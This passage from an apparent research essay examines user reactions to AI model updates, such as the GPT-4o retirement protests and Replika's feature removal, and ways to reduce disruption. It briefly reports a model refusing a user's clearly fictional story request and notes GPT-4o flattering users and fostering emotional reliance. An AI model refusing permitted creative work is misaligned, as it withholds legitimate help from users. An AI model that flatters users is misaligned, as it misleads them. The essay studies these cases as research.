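Another weakness of Wu's figures is that the posts were sorted by GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute. So far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing one person's coding with the majority answer of five models on 200 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.62 for trust and relationship and 0.52 for support and history. That is high enough to show that relationships came up more often than shared work, but too low to rely on the exact figures.

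OpenAI describes a different mix of complaints. The company wrote that it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as "creative ideation" and preferred the model's style and warmth. People whose work was disrupted may have written to the company or repaired their prompts instead of joining a campaign. The hashtag studies therefore probably understate the loss of skill, though nobody knows by how much.

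### Four kinds of complaint

The reasons in these posts fall roughly into four groups, which the table matches to Wu's categories. A post could cite two reasons, so the percentages overlap. Users also appealed to the public interest or social ethics in 25.2% of posts, and these appeals don't fit any one group.

| Complaint | What the person has lost | Closest reasons in Wu's posts |
|---|---|---|
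| Lost skill | Wording, expectations and checks learned on the old model | Personalised support and shared history, 11.4% |
| Lost quality | Answers as good or as pleasant as before | Style and quality of responses, 30.6%; no equivalent replacement, 28.2% |
| Lost control | A say in which model to use and when to change | User rights and legitimacy, 29.2% |
| Lost relationship | A particular companion | Trust and relational continuity, 36.7% |

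Research on relearning could have predicted the complaints about lost skill. The users Lai quotes had learned the model's quirks and built procedures around its output, and one called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business". We would expect such users to experience negative transfer and a dip in performance. The research also predicts that performance recovers with practice, but we can say little about whether it did, because GPT-4o was restored. A subscriber who went back to GPT-4o in August and stayed until February could have avoided learning GPT-5 for those six months, so her second protest doesn't show that relearning had failed.

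Complaints about lost quality need a different explanation, because a worse model would disappoint even people who had never used the old one. Technology journalist Andrew Grush made such a complaint about Anthropic's models in July 2026. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Claude to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. It refused, even after he explained that the story was fiction. He then tried the same prompts in a new conversation with Sonnet 5, and it wrote the story without objecting.

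Grush's experience illustrates how hard such complaints are to interpret, though it can't show how many people had this problem. He suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards after the government's action against Fable 5. He may be right, but a model that refuses once and complies the next time could have been just as inconsistent before any such change.

### Whether the newer models were colder

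The most common complaint about quality was that GPT-5 had less warmth or empathy than GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. Three models went through each conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies. An automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on several qualities that a clinical psychologist had defined.

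| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice. Some conversations showed much larger gaps than the averages. In one with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy.

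Their evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion. The instructions for every model included "Be warm", which could have removed the difference users were complaining about. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the GPT-5 that subscribers got in August 2025, and they used all three models through the API instead of ChatGPT. No human rated the replies, and the judging software belongs to a company that the first author founded. Average scores were also near 9 out of 10, which left little room for one model to stand out.

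Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o nevertheless felt warmer because its replies varied more and people remember the best ones. Its empathy scores did vary more than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's varied even more, and nobody campaigned to keep o4-mini. The researchers say this is because few people chatted with it. When the average score is close to the maximum, a wide spread can also come mostly from bad replies.

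Human readers have compared GPT-4o with the full GPT-5, but only as writers of fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students read 40 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written which. GPT-5 received 60% of the votes for the better story in 20 pairs and 63% in the other 20, where it had spent longer reasoning. Those leads could be due to chance. On empathy, GPT-5 won 69% of the votes in both sets, which is unlikely to be due to chance, so these readers did not find it colder than GPT-4o.

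The same experiment gives a reason to distrust automated judges. The researchers had tuned their judge to match human ratings of earlier stories, yet it chose GPT-5's story in all 40 pairs. A similar judge could have missed real differences in Keeman and Keeman's conversations or reported differences that didn't exist.

Some evidence suggests that a newer model can be worse at conversation. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), human annotators tended to prefer GPT-3.5's conversational replies to those of GPT-4o, the newer model that protesters called irreplaceable. When the researchers examined 60 of the replies on which the scores differed, GPT-4o seemed wordier and less engaging.

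*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) gives GPT-5 a warmth score of zero and treats this as objective support for protesting users' reports, but the score is not convincing evidence. GPT-5's replies in that test averaged eight characters, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o. Replies that short have no room for warmth and look more like a technical fault than a personality.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that ChatGPT flattered people less with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, which is still the best evidence of a real change. A user who missed being agreed with might well call this a loss of empathy, while under a clinical rubric it would count as neutral or even as an improvement, and both could be accurate descriptions of the same replies.

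### Who gets to decide

Complaints about control have little to do with how the new model performs. One user whom Lai quotes wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The September rerouting is an even clearer case. The other model might have given a better answer, but the software used it when the subscriber had selected GPT-4o. A theory based on rules predicts the same disruption whether people choose to change models or are forced to, because they have the same number of rules to relearn.

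Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to resist when someone takes away a freedom. Lai looked for it by searching the posts for certain words. Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of the others. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 16 contained claims about rights. Expressions of grief or betrayal were not significantly more common in posts about lost choice than in other posts.

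Part of this link may come from overlap between the word lists. Lai describes the lists as separate, but gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercion language and "consent" as an example of rights language, so one phrase could count as both. The search also found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers judged to describe a loss of choice.

Wu identified 27,560 posts in which protesters made a demand. In 46.3% of these, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility. They asked for access to GPT-4o in 42.1% and for compensation or a similar remedy in 1.1%. Even a replacement that was better in every way would not have met the most common demand. Research on fair procedures, which covers how people judge a decision by the way it was made, is therefore more useful here than a learning curve.

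In Wu's sample, 3.5% of the posts with demands asked for a lasting way to preserve or run the model, such as publishing its weights so that people could run it themselves. These demands raise a question of ownership. Users had supplied the prompts, nicknames and shared history, but OpenAI owned the model that made them work, so users could lose the use of what they had built even if they kept the transcripts.

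### Replika and the loss of a companion

An earlier update caused similar grief, though the technical change was much smaller. Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, and many users treat theirs as a romantic partner. In February 2023, under pressure from Italian regulators, the company removed erotic roleplay without warning. Companions that had taken part the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

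De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. The average number of posts a day rose from 93 to 374, and the share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts that mentioned mental health problems increased from 4 to 63, and posts with the word "refund" from 3 to 321. The researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad. In 40 of them, people linked their sadness to losing their Replika altogether, although the app, the account and the companion's name were still there.

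Users reacted more strongly to this update than the theory of common elements would predict. Nearly everything they had learned still applied, but they were not judging the update by that. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people judged whether someone was still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memories. A companion that turns cold can therefore seem like a different person. Lai quotes a GPT-4o user who likewise said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

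*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of companion services in China, argues from earlier cases that users may not see a companion as the same one even if the provider keeps the service running and saves their records. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five Reddit communities, found that people distinguished the companion from the technology it ran on, and that they disagreed about who had caused the change and whether it was final. These are questions for research on grief, and users can't answer them by practicing with the new version.

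To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked people who used companion apps to imagine an update and rate their reactions from 0 to 100. In one experiment, with 320 people, the companion either stayed the same or became cold and uninterested. Some participants could also return to the old version, which reduced mourning when the companion had become cold. In another experiment, with 302 people, the companion stayed the same, got better at understanding language, or became able to talk to, and love, thousands of users at once.

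| Imagined update, with no option to go back | Mourning if nothing changed | Mourning after the update |
|---|---|---|
| The companion becomes cold | 8.5 | 50.6 |
| It understands language better | 13.9 | 21.4 |
| It can love many users at once | 13.9 | 40.0 |

People agreed that the second and third updates made the companion more capable, but they still mourned more than people whose companion hadn't changed. Improving the companion's understanding of language also raised their sense that they had lost the original companion, from 18 to 46. These users seem unlikely to have lost any skill.

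A researcher who tested only for lost skill could easily misread the reactions of heavy users. Practised users would lose most, as predicted, but attachment could also explain this, because people who spend more time with a model both learn more about it and tend to become more attached to it. De Freitas and colleagues found that the sense of a lost identity led to more mourning among people who had invested more in their subscriptions. A better test would compare people with equal practice on different tasks, such as a year of editing spreadsheets and a year of evening conversations. If skill were the main loss, the two groups should recover at similar rates as they practised with the new model.

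*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of such events, covers 30 changes on 19 platforms, including ChatGPT, between February 2023 and May 2026. The researchers found that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose on Reddit as soon as the changes took effect. Several of these reactions were stronger when the change removed more of what had sustained users' relationships with their companions. But unless a change had completely ended access to a companion, the researchers included it only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly. The results can therefore help explain why some upsetting changes are worse than others, but they can't show how often ordinary updates upset users.

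### How much change aversion could explain

Much of the protest might have followed any replacement, since people dislike losing anything familiar, as Google's designers argued about redesigns. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Blinded readers didn't find GPT-5's stories colder, and people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment mourned a little even when the imagined update was a clear improvement.

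In the experiment, improving the companion's language raised mourning by 7.5 points and making it cold raised mourning by 42, so change in itself might account for roughly 18% of the reaction to a cold companion. This estimate comes from comparing two groups who answered questions about imaginary events, and the dislike of change could be much larger or smaller in a real update. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that change aversion explains the whole reaction.

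Change aversion is supposed to fade, so how long complaints last should help to separate the explanations. On Reddit, the negative share of posts about Replika stayed above its earlier level on almost every day until the data ended, nearly four weeks after the update. The GPT-4o protest grew again in February, but OpenAI had just announced a second removal, giving users a new change to react to. Neither record follows the same people for long enough to show whether their aversion faded, and a count of posts can also fall because the angriest users have left.

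A blind test would separate the quality of the replies from users' reaction to the model they think wrote them. Researchers could give former GPT-4o users new replies to their old messages, some from GPT-4o and some from its replacement, and tell them truthfully or falsely which model wrote each one. These invented ratings out of 7 show how to read the result.

| | Told it is GPT-4o | Told it is GPT-5 |
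|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 lowers the rating by 1.2 points, with 0.4 due to the replies and 0.8 to the name. The effect of the name would still mix change aversion with attachment to GPT-4o and anger at OpenAI, so the researchers would have to repeat the test over several months. Change aversion should shrink as people get used to GPT-5, but a grievance about fairness might last until OpenAI dealt with it. Ratings from people who had never used either model would show which replies were better.

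To measure lost skill, researchers would also need to record the results of people's work before and after the switch, including people who never complained. Only OpenAI could do all of this well, because it has the usage records and never published a snapshot of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew.

Even a perfect blind test would not measure everything people mourned. Rui's user might prefer GPT-5's reply when she doesn't know which model wrote it, and still want Rui's.

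## Tests of ways to reduce the disruption

If people struggle after an update because they have to relearn, any measure that leaves them less to relearn should help, so testing a remedy also tests that explanation. Most tests so far are weak because engineers usually checked the remedy against stored questions, without giving the updated model to anyone who had used the old one.

### Training a model to keep its old answers

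A developer can train a new model to keep the old one's correct answers. Bansal and colleagues, whose game showed that people benefit from compatible updates, proposed a way to do this. Training works by reducing a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. They replaced the ordinary loss L with

L + λ·D

where D is the loss on only the cases that the old model got right. An error in one of those cases counts in both terms, so it costs the new model more than an error the old model also made. The developer chooses λ. At zero, the old model has no influence on training. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible but usually less accurate.

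Suppose the old model gets 80 cases in 100 right and the developer can choose between two new models. Let L be the share of all cases that a new model gets wrong, and D the share of all cases that it gets wrong but the old model got right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases right in 100 | 90 | 88 |
| Errors in cases the old model got right | 8 | 2 |
| L + λ·D | 0.10 + 0.08λ | 0.12 + 0.02λ |
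| Errors missed by someone who checks only the old trouble spots | 8 | 2 |
| Errors missed by someone who checks nothing | 10 | 12 |

Model B has the lower combined loss when λ is above one third. It is better for an experienced user who checks only the 20 cases the old model got wrong, but worse for a newcomer who checks nothing. The best value of λ therefore depends on how many users have learned where the old model fails, which the provider can't learn from a benchmark.

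According to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a summary of this research, developers can train a more compatible update without a significant loss of accuracy. When more compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, Microsoft recommends explaining to users how the model has changed.

A developer can also tailor the loss to an individual user, since errors in cases that user never submits don't harm them. In experiments, this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. A chat provider would find this hard to do because millions of people with different habits share the same model.

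The experiments with people and the experiments with training have been run separately. In the game, the researchers set the assistant's errors by hand rather than training a model with the new loss. Nobody seems to have trained a compatible language model and then tested it on people who had used the version it replaced.

### Compatible language models

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended compatibility training to models that write text. Many companies add an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one job, to a general-purpose model. When the general-purpose model changes, they have to train a new adapter, and some answers that used to be right come out wrong.

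MUSCLE trains the new adapter further. At each word or piece of a word in a training answer, the adapter learns to match the new model's probabilities if it already predicts the right one, and the old model's if it doesn't. The aim is to use the old model's knowledge only where the new model does poorly.

| Update | Test | Newly wrong answers: ordinary update | Newly wrong answers: MUSCLE | Accuracy: ordinary update | Accuracy: MUSCLE |
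|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Language understanding | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | Common sense | 9.9% | 7.0% | 75.5% | 78.9% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Language understanding | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | School maths | 5.9% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | School maths | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

In the best case, the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, MUSCLE reduced newly wrong answers by 41% and raised the compatibility score from 0.86 to 0.92. But the model's total errors also fell by 24%. If newly wrong answers had fallen in proportion to total errors, over half of the 41% reduction would have come from better accuracy rather than from protecting old answers. MUSCLE did little when the new model was already much better than the old one. In the last row, it lowered accuracy by three points, which is unsurprising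 because Phi 1 got only 3.4% of the problems right and had almost no correct answers to preserve.

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that consistency matters even when both models are wrong, because users may have found ways to cope with a familiar mistake. This is plausible: if the office worker knows that the model always turns "ten working days" into "ten days", she can correct it at a glance, but she could miss a different error in the same place. The researchers measured how often wrong answers changed but did not test whether the changes bothered anyone. They also acknowledge that their method could pass the old model's biases on to the new one.

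Protecting old answers can interfere with an update's purpose. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with classifiers that gain new categories. It protects the existing categories by preserving their margins, roughly how far the right category's score exceeds the next highest, but the model may then learn the new categories less well. Other researchers set a maximum rate of new errors in advance, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes, or keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case.

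Sheng and Lu demonstrated a version of the last approach, in which software sends the questions most likely to go wrong back to the old model. The software relies on signals from inside the models, so ordinary customers of a closed model could not use this method, though the provider could. It also requires running both models, which Echterhoff and colleagues say is often infeasible because of the models' size. People would get answers from two models without knowing which one had answered, so they might find it harder to learn when either is likely to be wrong.

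### Software that adapts for the user

An update would also disrupt users less if the new system learned their habits. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Heirloom* for AI models that run on a phone. Such a model can learn, for example, how the phone's owner tags films, through a personal adapter trained on the phone. When the manufacturer replaces the underlying model, the adapter may not work with the new one.

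Heirloom has the old personal model tag film descriptions stored on the phone, then trains a new adapter to give similar answers. The researchers tested it on the film histories of 19 people. In two upgrades, replacing the personal adapter with the manufacturer's standard one lowered accuracy by 15.4 and 12.1 percentage points, while Heirloom kept accuracy at its earlier level. On one phone, the transfer took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery. None of the 19 people used the upgraded phones, so the study didn't test whether they would notice a difference. The new adapter can also copy the old model's mistakes, because it learns from that model's answers and not from the user's own choices.

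Automatic prompt rewriting failed in a test with people. In Jahani and colleagues' image experiment, a third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrites each prompt. This group scored 0.0069 higher than people using DALL-E 2, while people whose DALL-E 3 prompts were left largely unchanged scored 0.0164 higher. The rewriting reduced the newer model's advantage by 58% (95% range: 40% to 76%). Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher when run on DALL-E 3, so people with automatic rewriting did no better than if they had kept writing for the old model.

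GPT-4 received the person's words but not the picture the person was trying to copy. It often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the meaning. These changes might have made the picture more attractive, but they made it a worse copy. People learned what DALL-E 3 could do by trial and error, and the rewriting probably made this harder, because someone who changed one word and got a different picture couldn't tell whether the new word or GPT-4's rewriting had caused the difference.

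GPT-4 rewrote prompts to improve pictures in general, and an automatic rewriter might do better if it were given the user's goal. The engineers in Tripathi and colleagues' paper had such a goal, defined by tests with known correct results, and used those tests to repair their prompts. An automatic rewriter could use such tests too, but only for work where someone has recorded what counts as a right answer.

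How people write prompts may also affect how much they need to rewrite later. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared two prompts that asked models to judge search results. In nearly every model family, models lost many more correct answers between versions with the prompt that led them through a rigid series of steps. The researchers suspect that a small change at one step can alter the final judgement. If so, specifying the output format, as Tripathi and colleagues did, may be safer than prescribing every step of the reasoning.

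### Telling users what has changed

Microsoft researchers' 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction advise designers to limit disruptive changes when they update a system and to tell users when its capabilities change. Mohanty and colleagues point out that the guidelines give little help in deciding what to tell users.

Telling users only that a model has changed may achieve very little. Such a notice can add only the belief that the model has changed, and in Mohanty and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, that belief hardly affected how carefully people worked. Those who thought the model had just changed scrolled through about two more results than usual, but they made no more comparisons and spent no more time on the search. One regular user in the diary study, who knew only that the model was new, came to think that it also read words written on the photographs.

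Mohanty and colleagues suggest describing an update by its effects on people's work instead of promising "better accuracy", but they did not test such descriptions. They also warn that people might favour a worse model if the provider presents it as an improvement.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the underlying problem update opacity, meaning that users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. He imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. A doctor who knows about the update can explain the difference but still can't tell which diagnosis to believe. Hatherley considers several remedies, including regular reports on how a model has changed, and argues that all have significant limitations or risks.

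The most useful notice for the office worker would be something like "check renewal dates in scanned contracts". Her provider probably can't write that notice, because it doesn't know what she uses the model for or which answers she has stopped checking. A list of every change that might affect somebody would be too long to read.

She could, however, detect changes herself. During *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI essay grading, the provider restricted access to an older model, Sonnet 4, for accounts like the researchers'. The researchers found out within hours because they kept sending the same test prompts with the model's randomness set to zero.

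Suppose that every morning the office worker reruns 50 old contracts whose correct details she knows and uses a spreadsheet to compare the results. If an update causes a new error in 4% of contracts, the first rerun has an 87% chance of revealing at least one (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). The rerun would also show her where to look for errors, which she couldn't learn from a general announcement. With spot checks alone, she would need 25 working days on average to catch her first new error. The calculation assumes that the old contracts resemble her current ones and that the model rarely makes random errors, which would cause false alarms.

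A fair experiment would give some experienced users no notice of an update, others a general notice, and others a notice listing the kinds of answers that had become less reliable. If disruption comes from outdated habits, only the specific notice should help users catch many more errors. Researchers do not appear to have tried this with a language model.

### Gradual rollout and style settings

Providers often move customers to a new version in stages so that they can stop if something goes wrong. This protects customers who haven't moved yet, but the change is no more gradual for those who have. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* recorded one such change from the user's side. Mistral, a French AI company, began moving accounts to a redesigned chatbot on 14 September 2026 and reached the researchers' account on 27 September. The main visible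 change in the interface was a new name for the private chat mode. But in a single step, the chatbot's comments on presidential actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, its average rating of the actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and it became less confident in its judgements.

A staged rollout can also cause a new problem for people who work together. For two weeks, colleagues who shared a prompt could have had different versions of the chatbot, so one person's advice about which answers to check might have been wrong for another.

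Staged rollouts would be a good way to measure disruption. A provider could move accounts to the new version in random order, then compare people who had just switched with people still using the old version, which both groups had learned. Li's warning about live tests would apply, since people with a better model may attempt harder tasks, but the provider could reduce that problem by giving both groups some identical tasks.

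Settings for tone and length might save people from correcting the model's style in every prompt. Mohanty and colleagues suggest labels such as "creative" and "precise", like the modes in Microsoft's Copilot, but this too is only a proposal. Like the menus that people arranged themselves, style settings may make people happier without making them much more productive. They help only if each setting keeps its meaning after an update, and the "Extended" thinking setting in GPT-5.2 did not. They also don't help when an update shifts the model's error boundary.

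### Keeping the old version

Parallel access lets people use both the old and new versions for a time, so they have nothing to relearn while they can stay on the old one. Small studies have tested it with people. In Mohanty and colleagues' diary study, users who had a button for switching models still chose the old one, alone or alongside the new one, for nearly half of their photographs. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, being able to go back to the old version reduced mourning for an AI companion whose replies had turned cold. Neither study measured whether parallel access helped people learn the new version.

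Keeping the old model available could even slow users' learning. Someone who goes back to it whenever the new model is frustrating gets less practice with the new one, as may have happened to some subscribers after OpenAI restored GPT-4o. If the old model is later removed, they face much the same relearning.

Going back also becomes more disruptive once people have adapted. According to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, returning to an older version can lose substantially more correct answers than the original upgrade did. For example, upgrading to the invented Model A loses 8 of the old model's 80 correct answers (10%), while going back loses 18 of Model A's 90 (20%), because the better model has more correct answers to lose. A button for going back is therefore most useful soon after an update, before people come to rely on what the new model does better.

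Fixed snapshots postpone relearning for longer, which can save effort when one update partly reverses another. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, agreement with human graders rose from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by more with Sonnet 4.6. Someone who skipped Sonnet 4.5 would have had to adjust once instead of twice. But the researchers lost access to Sonnet 4 before they had finished using it.

OpenAI's notice periods have ranged from a year for one API model to about two weeks for GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT. A company with tests can use that time to fix its prompts. A chat user benefits only if the replacement is already available and they know which of their habits to test on it.

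Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The company could therefore bring a model back, but running a model costs much more than storing it, and users can't run these models themselves because the weights are private.

Running an old model is expensive mainly when few people use it, because the provider has to keep machines ready even when they do little work. If a model needs at least eight processors at $2 an hour each, running it costs at least $140,000 a year, which is about 14 cents a person for a million users but $140 a person for a thousand. A provider could charge the remaining users more, though those who depend most on the old model may not be able to afford it.

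Safety is a harder problem, because the behaviour that some people want to keep may be what the provider wants to remove. Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". A provider can add safeguards to an old model without retiring it, but that is also a model update and can cause the same kind of protest, as OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations did.
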